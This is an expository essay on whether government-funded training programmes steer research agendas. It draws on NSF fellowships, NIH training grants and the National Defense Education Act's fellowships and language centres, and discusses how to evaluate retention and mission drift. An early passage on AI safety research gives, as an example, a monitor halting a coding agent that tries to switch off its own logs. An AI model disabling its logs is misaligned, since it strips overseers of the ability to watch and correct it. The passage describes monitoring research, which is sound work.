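# How state-funded talent pipelines steered the research agendas of past technical fields

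## How a government training programme could steer research

Governments often create talent pipelines, programmes that recruit people and pay them to train for work that officials expect the country to need. The United States built several during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Washington raised research spending and awarded large numbers of graduate fellowships, some of them under the National Defense Education Act, according to the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the best and brightest*. Some governments, most directly the British, now pay for doctoral training in AI safety, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems. If a government pays to train AI safety researchers, does it also choose which safety problems they study?

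AI safety covers several kinds of work that have little in common except their aim. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. A researcher might prove that a program written by an AI never opens a file outside one folder. Such a proof gives a complete guarantee as long as its assumptions hold, but according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), nobody could yet use these methods to give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. Assurance of autonomous machines means gathering evidence that a robot, car or drone acts safely where it will operate, such as evidence that a warehouse robot stops when someone steps out from behind a shelf.

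Other researchers work on language models. Alignment researchers try to make a model act as its developers and users intend, and monitoring researchers check whether it does. A monitor might read all of a coding agent's commands and halt the agent if it tries to switch off its own logs. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help cause harm, for example by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. A logician, a control engineer, a machine-learning researcher and a virologist would each be well prepared for one of these areas and a beginner in the rest.

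O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to score 105 research areas on importance and on tractability, which they defined as whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Six of the ten areas with the highest combined scores were tests of dangerous capabilities, and practical work generally ranked above theory. The ranking is not very reliable, because only three or four people rated most of the top areas. The two-year period also counts against slow work, and eight areas, including research into the inner workings of models, scored high on importance but low on tractability. American science doctorates took roughly seven years on average around 2000, according to the National Research Council's *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001), so a student who chose a topic from this ranking in 2025 might finish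 in 2032, long after the two years the survey considered.

### Who chooses the topic

Governments support students in four main ways, and a different person has the largest say over the topic under each.

The Association of American Universities defines a fellowship as money that a funder awards to a named student, who can use it at any university. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, has run its Graduate Research Fellowship Program since 1952. Fellows receive three years of support, currently with a stipend of $37,000 a year. They owe no service in return and can move to another university after the first year. NSF says the programme is meant to give them freedom to pursue their own research ideas.

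That freedom has limits. Applicants for 2027 must pick from a fixed list of subfields, and their choice affects which reviewers judge them. The list includes artificial intelligence, machine learning, and formal methods and verification, but not AI safety. NSF has also said it will emphasise research areas that match the administration's priorities, and fellows need its approval for major changes of scope.

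The funder of a training grant sets its subject, while the university department that receives it designs the training and picks the trainees. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US federal funder of biomedical research, the director of each training programme selects trainees and develops their courses and supervised research. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, requires the programmes it supports to focus on cancer, under NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Institutional Research Training Grant* (2023). Departments can also use training grants to build programmes in new fields, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). A government could therefore use them to start AI safety teaching at universities where no staff yet teach it.

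A research assistantship is a student's pay from a professor's research grant. The professor proposes a project, an agency decides whether to fund it, and the student works on it. Students choose mostly by choosing a supervisor. The work usually overlaps with their own thesis, though some assistants work on unrelated topics, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's guidance, *What is a Research Assistant?*

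The fourth arrangement is a scholarship with a service obligation, which requires recipients to work for the government, or in the field, for a set time or else repay the money. The sponsor cares mostly about the job they take afterwards. Students must study an eligible subject but can often choose freely within it, and the steering begins when they graduate and start working on an agency's problems.

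People in American science policy have long argued about whether professors or students should have more control. According to the National Research Council, a committee of the National Academies complained in 1995 that assistantships serve the needs of a project more than those of the student, and that they make enrolment depend on agencies' budgets. Around 2000, the economist Paul Romer proposed portable fellowships so that students could take their money to new kinds of programme. By his account, opponents said publicly that nobody had enough evidence about the effects of a change, while prominent scientists privately defended the apprenticeship system as crucial to academic science.

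### How the United States supports graduate students now

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of NSF, surveys all American universities that grant research degrees in science, engineering and some health fields. *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026) gives its count for autumn 2024. The table shows the main form of support for full-time doctoral students, from NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*. A traineeship is a student's place on a training grant.

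| Main form of support, 2024 | All doctoral students | Computer and information sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Teaching assistantship | 23.5% | 25.7% |
| Fellowship | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Self-support | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Other | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Traineeship | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Number of students | 274,601 | 20,604 |

These figures cover money from every source. The federal government was the main supporter of 24.7% of doctoral students and 22.5% of those in computer science, while universities were the main supporter of about 60% in both groups, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*. The federal share probably understates federal influence. The National Research Council pointed out that a survey records each student's main source at one moment, and many students draw on several sources before they finish.

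NIH supported 33.6% of federally funded doctoral students in 2024, NSF 28.3%, the Department of Defense 9.6% and the Department of Energy 7.8%. In computer science, however, NSF supported 57.1%, Defense 17.1% and NIH 7.1%, according to NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*. NSF was the main supporter of about one in eight of all computer science doctoral students, including those without federal funding, so a change in its priorities could affect a good part of the field.

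Most federal money reaches students through research grants. In 2021, 69% of federally supported graduate researchers were paid indirectly, through grants to universities, according to the Government Accountability Office's *STEM* (2026). Fellowships, traineeships and training grants made up 4.5% of federal science and engineering support for universities in the 2024 financial year, while research and development made up 93.7%, according to NCSES's *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher Education Declined* (2026). The number of full-time graduate students on traineeships fell from 17,965 in 1979 to 12,113 in 2024, by NCSES's count, while the total number of full-time students more than doubled.

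A government that wanted to change what doctoral students work on could therefore do more by changing what its research grants pay for than by founding a modest fellowship. In computer science, however, only 310 doctoral students held traineeships in 2024, so a programme with 100 new places would increase that number by almost a third at little cost.

Nobody has settled which way of funding students works best. In 2022 Congress told NSF to commission a study of how fellowships, traineeships and other kinds of funding affect students, and to publish it by August 2023. GAO found that NSF had not begun the study by March 2026.

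### Three outcomes to measure

A field's direction is the set of problems and methods that the people in it work on. Researchers can measure it by counting awards, enrolments, theses or papers by topic, but raw counts mislead. Scientific American (2026) reported that 103 of the latest NSF fellowships went to AI or machine learning, 17% more than the year before. In the same year the total rose from about 1,500 to the 2,500 that NSF announced, so the share for AI and machine learning fell from roughly 6% to 4%.

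Enrolment figures have a different weakness, because students respond to much besides government. The number of American master's students in the NCSES category that includes artificial intelligence rose from 3,419 in 2020 to 9,130 in 2024. Federal money was the main support for 2.2% of full-time master's students in computer and information sciences in 2024, and 76.8% paid their own way, so jobs are a likelier explanation for the rise than training policy. More research money doesn't reliably bring in more students either. The National Research Council found that federal funding for university astronomy research grew by 46.9% between 1993 and 1999 while full-time graduate enrolment fell by 4.7%. Cuts were a better predictor, since the Council found no field among those it examined where research funding fell and enrolment rose.

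Retention is the share of trainees still working in the intended field or sector after a stated time. Measuring it requires tracing trainees for years and deciding which jobs count, and that decision can change the result a great deal. For example, *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* measures success by whether trainees obtain primarily research faculty positions in academia (T32 is NIH's code for a training grant). By that measure, a trainee who joined the safety team at an AI company would count as a loss, even though a programme that wanted more people working on AI safety anywhere would count the same person as a success.

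Mission drift is a programme's gradual move away from the purpose it was funded for. An evaluator can look for it by comparing the founding law and first calls for applications with later calls, budgets and lists of award winners. NSF's fellowships may be a current case. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards* reports that the programme began as support for talented people rather than particular projects, and found striking differences by field in the 2025 competition. The latest call also excludes research on science education for the first time, the American Institute of Physics reported.

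Biology researchers had feared a shift towards AI and quantum science. However, Scientific American found that biology's share of awards recovered from 14% in 2025 to 19% in 2026. NSF could also reply that the programme has always existed to strengthen the national workforce, and that governments may revise their view of what the workforce needs. Whether a change counts as drift depends on which statement of the programme's purpose the evaluator uses.

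### Why a high retention rate proves little

Sponsors like to quote retention rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose a programme trains 100 people in AI safety, and 80 of them still work in the field five years later. Of 100 comparable people without the training, 60 do. About 60 of the trainees would probably have stayed anyway, so the programme accounts for about 20. If each place cost $100,000, the government spent $10 million, or about $500,000 for each additional researcher. Dividing the total by all 80 who stayed gives $125,000, which understates the cost of adding a researcher.

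The 100 people without the training are the comparison group, used to estimate what trainees would have done without the programme. That estimate is unreliable if the two groups differed from the start. Suppose the selectors favoured applicants who had already published on AI safety, and 75 of every 100 such people stay in the field with or without help. The programme then added about 5 researchers, and the other 15 in the first estimate came from a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who was chosen rather than by the programme.

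Romer described the same problem in research on business subsidies. Firms that won grants from a federal small-business programme grew faster than similar firms a researcher chose afterwards for comparison. The grants might have caused the faster growth, but the application process was also designed to find promising firms. The same problem affects studies of student funding. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that biomedical doctoral students funded mainly by research assistantships were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely to take research jobs than those on fellowships, according to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*. Closer supervision may explain the difference, since professors have a stake in training their own assistants, but students who already wanted research careers may also have sought out assistantships.

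Rejected applicants make a better comparison group because they also wanted the award enough to apply. Winners of one NIH postdoctoral fellowship were nearly 6% more likely than rejected applicants to receive an R01, the agency's standard grant for independent researchers, according to *The increasing importance of fellowships and career development awards*. Reviewers presumably rated the winners higher, so this comparison would exaggerate the effect of the money. But writing the application may itself be useful training, as *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* suggests, and in that case the rejected applicants also got part of the benefit, which would make the programme's effect look smaller.

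Comparing only applicants near the funding cut-off reduces the first bias. Suppose reviewers rank 500 applicants and the money covers the top 100. The applicants in 95th and 105th place hardly differ, while those in 1st and 500th probably differ a great deal, and another panel might well have reversed the order of the borderline pair. If the careers of people just above the line diverge sharply from those just below it, the award is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs a firm cut-off and enough people near it, and the results apply only to borderline candidates, so they reveal little about applicants strong enough to win under any rule.

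NSF's fellowships come close to offering such a test. In 2026 the agency gave 1,470 unsuccessful applicants an honorable mention, and it reserves the right to contact both them and the fellows when it evaluates the programme. But it also considers applicants' academic level and geographic spread, which makes the cutoff between the two groups less clear. Romer's proposal would have avoided this problem. He wanted the government to take a large pool of promising students, such as the more than 100,000 a year who passed the advanced placement exam in calculus, and offer graduate fellowships to a random subgroup. Any large difference that later appeared between the groups would then be the effect of the offer.

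All of these comparisons work for research topics as well as careers. If 30 of 100 fellows and 10 of 100 near-miss applicants wrote theses on formal verification (again, invented numbers), the fellowship shifted about 20 theses to that topic. Many near-miss applicants would still earn doctorates, on assistantships or university money, so the comparison would be between topics chosen on the fellowship and topics chosen under other funding, which is what a government hoping to steer a field would want to know. It would miss the programme's effects on people it didn't fund. If a department hired a verification specialist to win a training grant, the specialist would also teach students who weren't on the grant, and some of them would end up in the comparison group.

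## National Defense Education Act graduate fellowships, 1958 to 1973

President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, eleven months after the Sputnik launch. Sputnik sped up the Act's passage, but supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass a general aid bill since 1947. According to Maher's *Divided by Loyalty*, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott succeeded by presenting a limited bill as an investment in national security, and moderate conservatives set aside their reluctance to involve the federal government in education. Ponte argues in *The First Line of Defense* (2016) that educators and officials had spent nearly two decades building the case that education was part of national defense, and that the Act was the result.

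The law's backers had different aims. According to Maher, progressives cared more about making federal student aid possible than about defence. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) reports that other people saw the Act as a way to reform school courses, and gives the example of a new high-school physics course with 56 films.

### What Congress paid for

In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the U.S. Congress declared that too few Americans had an education in science, mathematics or modern languages, and that the country's security required more trained people. The law had ten parts, called titles. Title II authorised $295 million over four years for student loans. Colleges had to give special consideration to able students who wanted to become schoolteachers, and to students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. Title III provided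 $75 million a year, mostly for school laboratories and equipment for teaching science, mathematics and languages. Other titles covered aptitude testing and counselling in secondary schools, and university centres for languages that few American colleges taught.

In section 102 of the act, Congress barred federal officials from any control over the curriculum, teaching, administration or staff of a school or university. The House Committee on Education and Labor stressed in its report on the bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), that its members had tried to preserve the tradition of state and local control over American education.

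The act barred federal officials from telling teachers how to teach, but Congress could still choose which subjects to subsidise. Under Title III, a state could recover half the cost of equipping a physics laboratory but nothing for a history library. It could use the money to buy printed materials for science classes, but not textbooks.

### The loyalty affidavit

In the final minutes of Senate deliberations, Senator Karl Mundt added a requirement that loan recipients swear loyalty to the United States and sign an affidavit that they did not belong to subversive organisations. The Senate accepted it without debate. Maher reports that 32 colleges and universities refused to join the loan programme, and another 166 protested publicly but took part. About 1,200 institutions joined the Act's various programmes, so outright refusal was rare.

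John F. Kennedy, then a senator, called the act's loyalty oath "distasteful, humiliating, and unworkable" for the people who had to administer it. Senator Strom Thurmond replied that the government forced nobody to participate. The Senate passed a repeal bill, but the House did not consider it in 1960, and the requirement remained until 1962, when Kennedy was president.

Harvard, which had its own scholarship money, was one of the universities that refused the loans. A poorer college would have found it harder to refuse. After the repeal, Harvard accepted $240,000 in the autumn of 1962, and by 1964 it was asking for $1 million, according to Braiterman in *NDEA Grants Ignite Debate Over Cold War Loyalty*. The dispute was about students' politics and did not affect what they studied, but it is a warning that a sponsor can attach conditions to training money late and with little thought.

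### How the fellowships worked

Title IV created the National Defense Fellowships for graduate students. Congress authorised 1,000 awards in the first financial year and 1,500 in each of the next three, and each award could last up to three years.

The House Committee on Education and Labor justified the fellowships mainly by pointing to a shortage of college teachers. It cited a study of 829 colleges, which together had 1,196 unfilled teaching posts in 1956. The share of new college teachers who held a doctorate had fallen from 31% to 23% in three years, and the committee expected enrolments to double by 1970. American universities were awarding about 9,000 doctorates a year, and no more than 5,000 of the recipients went into college teaching. A presidential committee had estimated that colleges would need between 15,000 and 22,500 new teachers a year. Even if every fellow finished and taught,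 1,500 fellows a year would meet a tenth of the lower estimate.

A university began by applying to the Commissioner of Education, the head of the federal Office of Education, for approval of a particular graduate programme. Under the statute he could approve it only if he found three things:

- The programme was new, or the university had expanded it.
- It would add substantially to the country's capacity to train college teachers, and spread that capacity more widely across the country.
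- The university would give preference to applicants interested in college teaching.

The Commissioner of Education could cap the number of fellows at any one university. The committee noted that only about 160 institutions awarded doctorates and that 25 to 30 of them each awarded more than 100 a year. It saw the most room for growth in about 75 institutions in the middle range.

The fellow received $2,000 in the first year, $2,200 in the second and $2,400 in the third, plus $400 a year for each dependant. The university received up to $2,500 a year per fellow towards the cost of the new or enlarged programme. Over three years, a fellow without dependants therefore received $6,600, while the university could receive up to $7,500. These payments gave departments a good reason to expand. A small history department that took on five extra doctoral students with these awards, for example, could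 receive up to $12,500 a year towards the cost.

Though called fellowships, these awards worked much like training grants. According to the National Academies' *Federal Support of Education*, part of a late-1960s survey of the mathematical sciences, the government gave them to universities in blocks and the universities chose the students, whereas other federal fellowships went straight from the agency to the student. Students couldn't take the money to a university of their choice. Unlike the sponsor of a typical training grant, Congress left the subject open.

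### Which subjects the fellows studied

Title IV left the initial choice of field to the universities that applied, the Commissioner who approved their programmes and the students. It listed no subjects and set no quota for science, but it required fellows to work essentially full time in the field in which they had won the award, so a chemistry fellow could not switch to economics and keep the fellowship.

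Later descriptions often miss that the Act's graduate fellowships were open to many fields. A timeline in Conlan's *The Evolution of a Problematic Partnership*, a history of federal involvement in higher education, describes them as being for science, mathematics, foreign languages, counselling and educational technology, which seems to combine several of the Act's titles. The House committee had said that it did not want one field developed "at the expense of another", and that colleges needed teachers in many fields.

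Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* says the Act later funded expansion in the humanities and social sciences as well, and Conlan lists 1964 amendments that extended the law to English, reading, history and geography. The Title IV fellowships needed no such amendment, since programmes in any of those subjects could qualify from the start.

*Fellowships for GSAS to Be Larger*, a Harvard Crimson article, describes how Harvard responded to a large expansion of the federal fellowships in the mid-1960s. Harvard generally paid its own graduate fellows no more than $1,740 a year, so it raised its stipends to compete and could then afford fewer fellowships. It also had to redesign its scheme for attracting better graduate students in the humanities and social sciences after only one year, which it probably would not have needed to do if the federal awards had gone only to scientists.

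Scientists and mathematicians also won federal fellowships. According to the National Academies, federal fellowships of all kinds, including those under the Act, supported 13% of full-time graduate students in the mathematical sciences in 1965–66.

None of this evidence establishes what shares of the fellowships went to the sciences, the humanities and the social sciences. Judging whether the programme steered anyone would also require the shares among other doctoral students. Even if fellows were more likely to be in science, that might only mean that science departments had been quicker to apply.

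### What became of the fellows

Despite their name, the fellowships had never been aimed mainly at defense, and the Office of Education continued to treat them as a programme for college teachers. Its own report on the first decade is titled *NDEA fellowships for college teaching, 1958-68* (Lindquist, 1971). This suggests that Title IV drifted little from its original mission, at least in its official purpose.

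The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) judged former fellows by three academic criteria: whether they earned a PhD, joined a university or college faculty, and advised doctoral dissertations. It also examined how long they took to get from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, and treated their plans on finishing the PhD as an early sign of how their careers would go.

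These are sensible measures of retention for a programme meant to produce college teachers, though a chemist who went into industry could meet only the first. They disadvantage the youngest fellows, because someone who started in 1973 had at most four years to finish a doctorate, find a post and take on a doctoral student before the study came out. Many fellows who finished around 1970, especially physicists, also faced a collapsing academic job market, which had nothing to do with the quality of their training.

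Even if a high proportion of fellows became professors, that would not show that the fellowships caused it, because universities had promised to prefer applicants who wanted to teach. A fairer comparison group would be students in departments that applied for a block of awards and narrowly failed to get one. Comparing whole departments would also measure any benefit to students without fellowships.

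The study's criteria do not include research topics. Adviser status is the criterion most relevant to a field's direction, because advisers influence what their students work on. But the number of fellows who became advisers does not show whether they taught the subjects and methods that Congress had in mind in 1958, or whether Congress had any in mind.

Nearly three decades later the White House asked for another review. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005) used available data and historical texts to examine four of the Act's titles, including the one that funded the fellowships. Flattau and colleagues concluded that the four titles contributed to general upward trends while they were in force, and that they helped students from a wider range of incomes attend and finish college.

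The second finding is plausible, given how much the Act put into student loans. The first is weak evidence of an effect because a rising trend would have occurred anyway. In 1958, before any of the money was available, the House committee predicted that college enrolments would double by 1970.

### Steering or growth

The best case for steering comes from the Act's other provisions, in which Congress openly favoured particular subjects through school equipment, loan preferences and language centres. It is doubtful that these measures moved many students into science. The New York Academy of Sciences' *A Case for American STEM Education* asserts that college enrolments in science and engineering stayed virtually flat throughout the 1960s, which would mean that their share of a fast-growing student population fell. Doctoral study may have been different, since the National Academies' survey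 projected that the number of mathematics PhDs would grow by 10% a year.

The fellowships were also small beside the government's other spending on universities. Once three full cohorts overlapped, about 4,500 fellows would have cost at most $21 million a year, before allowances for dependants. By Conlan's estimates, universities spent about $1.4 billion of federal research money in 1962, more than sixty times as much. Most such money went to the sciences, according to *Life with Uncle*, a 1967 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. A physics fellow would often have depended on a professor's research grant for equipment. In that case, the agency that funded the grant had more say over the topic than the Office of Education did.

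Fellowships mattered more in subjects that need little equipment. In mathematics, federal fellowships supported 1,203 graduate students in 1965–66, while about 750 held federally funded research assistantships. The National Academies' survey called federal support for students, together with research grants, decisive in making the United States pre-eminent in mathematics. That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because the survey was written by mathematicians asking for more of both. It also concerns the size and strength of the field, not whether the money pushed mathematicians towards one kind of mathematics.

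Title IV probably did more to change where people studied than what they studied. Congress tied the money to new and growing programmes and asked for a wider geographical spread. Candidates had to apply through a particular university and heard the result a month before Harvard announced its own awards. Harvard feared that good applicants would take a federal fellowship elsewhere instead of waiting. Its president, Nathan Pusey, admitted that the first reaction was "shock and dismay", and the dean of its graduate school asked the Office of Education to agree to a joint announcement date.

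## Language and area studies under the National Defense Education Act

Title VI of the act let federal officials choose which subjects to support, a power they lacked over the graduate fellowships. The U.S. Congress told the Commissioner of Education to support a modern language if the federal government, business, industry or education needed people who knew it and adequate teaching was not readily available. Universities could also spend the money on history, economics, anthropology and other fields that help students understand the places where people speak the language. Scholars call this combined study of a region's languages and society "area studies."

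The government could pay up to half the cost of setting up and running a university centre. The Commissioner could also pay stipends to advanced students if there was reasonable assurance that they would later teach a language in higher education or do other public service. This was much looser than a service obligation, since Congress set no length of service and required no repayment.

The list of needed languages grew quickly, according to *Study of Foreign Languages and Related Areas* (Staats, 1978), an audit for the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. In March 1959 the Commissioner gave first priority to Arabic, Chinese, Hindustani, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. He judged that universities already taught enough French, German, Italian and Spanish. In June he added 18 second-priority languages, including Korean, Swahili and Turkish, and within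 the next year or so he added another 59. The list then had more than 80 languages, so it did very little to narrow the choice.

A Title VI centre drew on several departments to build a programme about one part of the world, but it was not itself a department and awarded no degrees. Most of the fellowships went to universities with centres. The universities nominated students, and the Office of Education chose among them. By 1978 the government had spent about $229 million on Title VI, including $88 million on fellowships, $81 million on centres and $47 million on research into language teaching and needs.

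### Enrolments in the needed languages

Enrolments in less commonly taught languages at American colleges and universities rose from 12,099 in 1960 to 63,928 in 1977. GAO used this term for nearly all languages except French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. Enrolments in those five languages peaked at 1,040,284 in 1968 and fell to 819,294 by 1977. Between 1960 and 1977, the less common languages' share of modern language enrolments rose from 2% to 7%, the direction Congress wanted.

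Staats warned readers not to credit Title VI with the national trends, because many other things affect which languages students choose. In a 1965–66 survey, 91% of institutions required a foreign language for entry or graduation, but only 61% did in 1974–75. The decline probably reduced enrollment in French and Spanish most, since students who take a language only to meet a requirement usually pick a familiar one.

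The figures for individual languages give more reason for doubt. The table shows some of them, taken from the Modern Language Association's counts in the audit.

| Language | Priority in 1959 | Enrolments, 1960 | Enrolments, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | First | 1,763 | 10,616 |
| Japanese | First | 1,539 | 9,604 |
| Arabic | First | 525 | 2,034 |
| Hebrew | Second | 3,779 | 22,371 |
| Swahili | Second | 22 | 1,694 |
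| Korean | Second | 168 | 87 |
| Hungarian | Second | 69 | 64 |
| Norwegian | Neither | 675 | 1,557 |
| Hawaiian | Neither | 50 | 555 |
| All less commonly taught | | 12,099 | 64,071 |

Enrolments in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese, all first-priority languages, grew 5.6-fold between 1960 and 1974, while those in all the other less common languages grew 5.1-fold. If federal money had been the main cause, the first group should have grown much faster than the second. Hebrew accounted for more than a third of the total growth, probably more because of students' interest in Israel and in their own heritage than because of defence policy.

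Total enrolments may be the wrong test, though, because most of these students were probably beginners and Title VI paid mainly for advanced work. Centre officials told GAO that the grants let them keep teaching languages with too few students to cover their costs. For a language like Thai, which had 71 students nationwide in 1974, it matters more whether any university still teaches it. Title VI looks better by that measure. According to a study cited in the National Academies' *Reducing Shortages of Foreign Language and Area Experts*, 55 universities with Title VI money taught 128 less common languages in 2001–02 and could have taught 98 more. They provided about 80% of American instruction in such languages. But the study came from a group of funded centres, and universities that already taught many languages were the most likely to win the grants.

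### Federal influence on the centres

Federal money covered only about 11% of the centres' costs, though the law allowed up to half. Staats thought this was too little for officials to interfere meaningfully, even if section 102 had let them. Centre directors said the grant was worth more than its face value, because the prestige of being a Title VI centre attracted money from other funders and their own universities. Sceptics argued that any great university would pay for area studies anyway, as it pays for law or medicine. Staats agreed, but replied that Congress had wanted more and better teaching than universities would provide on their own. Nobody had the data to measure how much the grants added.

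Between 1959 and 1976, 8,620 people associated with the centres earned doctorates. About 2,700 of them specialised in Latin America, 1,400 in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and 900 each in Africa and East Asia. These figures, which GAO took from another source, cover graduates in any department who had at least 15 credit hours, or roughly five courses, in language and area studies. The total therefore includes people who owed their careers to Title VI as well as economists and historians who might have written the same thesis without it.

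Officials also had trouble saying which specialists the country needed. Until about 1972 they assumed that the shortage was so great that support for almost any uncommon language would help. Vietnamese was on neither of the 1959 priority lists, and American universities had only 20 students of it in 1965 and 19 in 1968, while the United States was at war in Vietnam. In 1978 the Office of Education was still awarding grants on the basis of a large survey of area programmes, led by the sociologist Richard Lambert, whose results it had received in 1972. Almost any applicant could claim to fit its 1977–78 fellowship priorities for Western Europe, which were anthropology, economics, geography, philosophy and religion, political economy, sociology, and every language except French, German, Italian and Spanish. Staats concluded that the national needs "remain undetermined", but he did not blame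 the officials, because he knew of no method of determining those needs whose benefits would outweigh its cost.

In *Beyond Growth*, a study paid for mainly by the Department of Defense, Lambert, Barber and colleagues (1984) sorted more than 7,000 publications from staff at 72 of the 76 centres by country, discipline and topic. They found important gaps in coverage and little research that bore directly on public or business policy. They blamed the separate decisions of federal research funders and a "laissez-faire selection of research topics", in which scholars followed the preferences of their own disciplines. Few social scientists were training as area specialists, and some existing specialists were turning to American subjects.

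The most direct evidence on whether Title VI steered research shows that, after 25 years, the government had helped universities study more of the world, but scholars still chose their own questions, and chose ones their disciplines rewarded. Lambert and colleagues wanted Washington to be more directive. They proposed a permanent system for spotting gaps and money for groups of five or six scholars, with their students, to work on topics of interest to policymakers. They also proposed a second tier of portable, four-year fellowships for students who had already shown that they knew a language and a region well.

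### Where the trainees went

RAND, a research organisation that has done much of its work for the US government, studied the job market before it studied the fellows. Berryman, Langer and colleagues (1979) found in *Foreign language and international studies specialists* that universities were producing too many PhDs in the field. Federal agencies were the main users of language and area skills, but agency staff who specialised in them damaged their careers. Businesses mostly wanted these skills in people who also had more marketable training, such as economics.

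McDonnell, Stasz and Madison (1983), in *Federal Support for Training Foreign Language and Area Specialists*, then examined former Title VI fellows' training, jobs and use of their skills. They concluded that universities had trained talented and motivated people well, but had changed the training little even though the job market had changed greatly. They argued that fellows' skills would go unused unless universities reshaped the training. Together, the two RAND studies suggest that the government lacked specialists partly because it offered too few attractive jobs, a problem that more fellowships could not fix.

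The National Research Council reviewed Title VI for Congress in 2007. Its committee had access to a Department of Education database in which each centre reported what its recent graduates were doing, again counting anyone with 15 credit hours as a graduate.

| Graduates of Title VI centres | Number | Higher education | Federal government | US military | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All degrees, 2000 | 43,615 | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 31.8% |
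| Master's, 2003 | 9,495 | 6.4% | 2.9% | 15.3% | 36.9% |
| Doctorates, 2003 | 1,542 | 46.4% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 18.5% |

Nearly half of the new doctoral graduates went into higher education, as Congress intended when it asked for students who would teach. It is harder to judge how many stayed in the field, because the database recorded a graduate's employer but not whether the job involved a language or a region. The share of master's graduates in the military is probably misleading. The Army sends serving officers to the centres for master's degrees, so at least some of these graduates were already serving when they enrolled.

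The Department reported that the share of doctoral graduates working in higher education, government or the military rose from 48.5% in 2001 to 71.8% in 2004, but a change of method could account for much of the apparent improvement. The committee could not reproduce these figures. For 2004 the Department had left out graduates who were unemployed, who had continued studying or whose jobs were unknown, and it could not explain its earlier method. In the 2003 figures in the table, leaving out those three groups raises the share in higher education, federal government or the military from 49% to 65%.

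Centres also found it hard to trace their graduates. Indiana University built its own database of 2,500 former students of Russia and Eastern Europe and e-mailed them every summer. Academics usually answered promptly, but graduates in government were often too busy to reply. Other centres said that graduates in sensitive government jobs were reluctant to report them. Both problems would make the federal share look lower than it was. The Department's measure would also count a PhD who analysed Iranian politics for a defence contractor as a private-sector employee, and therefore as a failure.

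The National Academies' *Key Areas of Concern* examined 11 evaluations of Title VI and related programmes. Recipients of the funding had carried out about half of them, and several of the 11 had low response rates or no comparison group. The report's committee said it could not judge whether the placement rates were good or bad without figures for similar graduates of universities that had no centre.

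More recent evidence covers only the fellows. GAO's *Employment Information for Key Grant Programs that Foster Expertise in World Languages* (2023) analysed a 2019 survey that universities sent to 4,728 fellows who had graduated between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 1,991 (42%) gave usable answers, although the U.S. Department of Education had told the White House budget office to expect a response rate of 85%, as in earlier rounds. Only 1,260 named the sector they worked in: 38% were in business, 24% in non-profit organisations, 13% in state governments (mostly at public universities and colleges), 9% in the federal government and 2% in the military.

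The federal share is several times higher than in the centres' figures, but the two groups differ. Fellows had won an award for language study, while many of the centres' graduates had taken only a few courses, and fellows had up to nine years to find a government job. People with successful international careers may have been more likely to reply. GAO could not check for this, and it found no comparable employment data for the centres.

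GAO also reported that almost three-quarters of fellows said they would have been likely or very likely to enter the same field without the fellowship, and about two-thirds said the same of their current job. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, but there is little other evidence. In a later survey of 2018–22 fellows, which drew more than 3,200 responses, nearly all respondents called the fellowship very important or essential to their choice of job, according to the South Asia Center's *Survey Results*. A grateful fellow can easily give both answers, but the question about what would have happened without the fellowship is closer to what a government needs to know.

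### Kramer, Heydemann and the purpose of Title VI

Martin Kramer, a historian and prominent critic of American Middle East studies, and the political scientist Steven Heydemann both obtained the Department's figures for the 43,615 graduates of 2000. Kramer calculated that about 3% were in federal or military jobs and called the rate "astonishingly low". He thought it should be at least 10%, because by his account Title VI paid about 10% of the cost of area studies programmes. Heydemann pointed out that Middle East centres sent more graduates into government service than centres for any other region except East Asia, and that more than a third of their graduates went into business. He concluded that critics were wrong to say these centres did not train people for business and government.

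Both readings fit the figures. Kramer compared the centres with a target he had set himself, while Heydemann compared Middle East centres with other centres. Missing data are a smaller problem for Kramer's argument than his target is, since about a fifth of the graduates with unknown jobs would have had to be in federal service to bring the total up to 10%. Most of the 43,615 graduates had bachelor's degrees, and it is unrealistic to expect a fifth, or even a tenth, of the undergraduates who take five courses on Latin America to join the government.

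From 1958 the act referred to the needs of business, industry and education as well as those of the federal government, and its stipends were meant first for future teachers. The present law likewise asks universities to encourage work in areas of need in education, business and the non-profit sector as well as government service. The 2007 committee concluded that the main statutory purpose of Title VI was to maintain a broad national stock of expertise, not to supply government agencies. The defenders of the centres have the better argument on this point, and a low rate of federal employment is not by itself evidence that the centres have drifted from their purpose.

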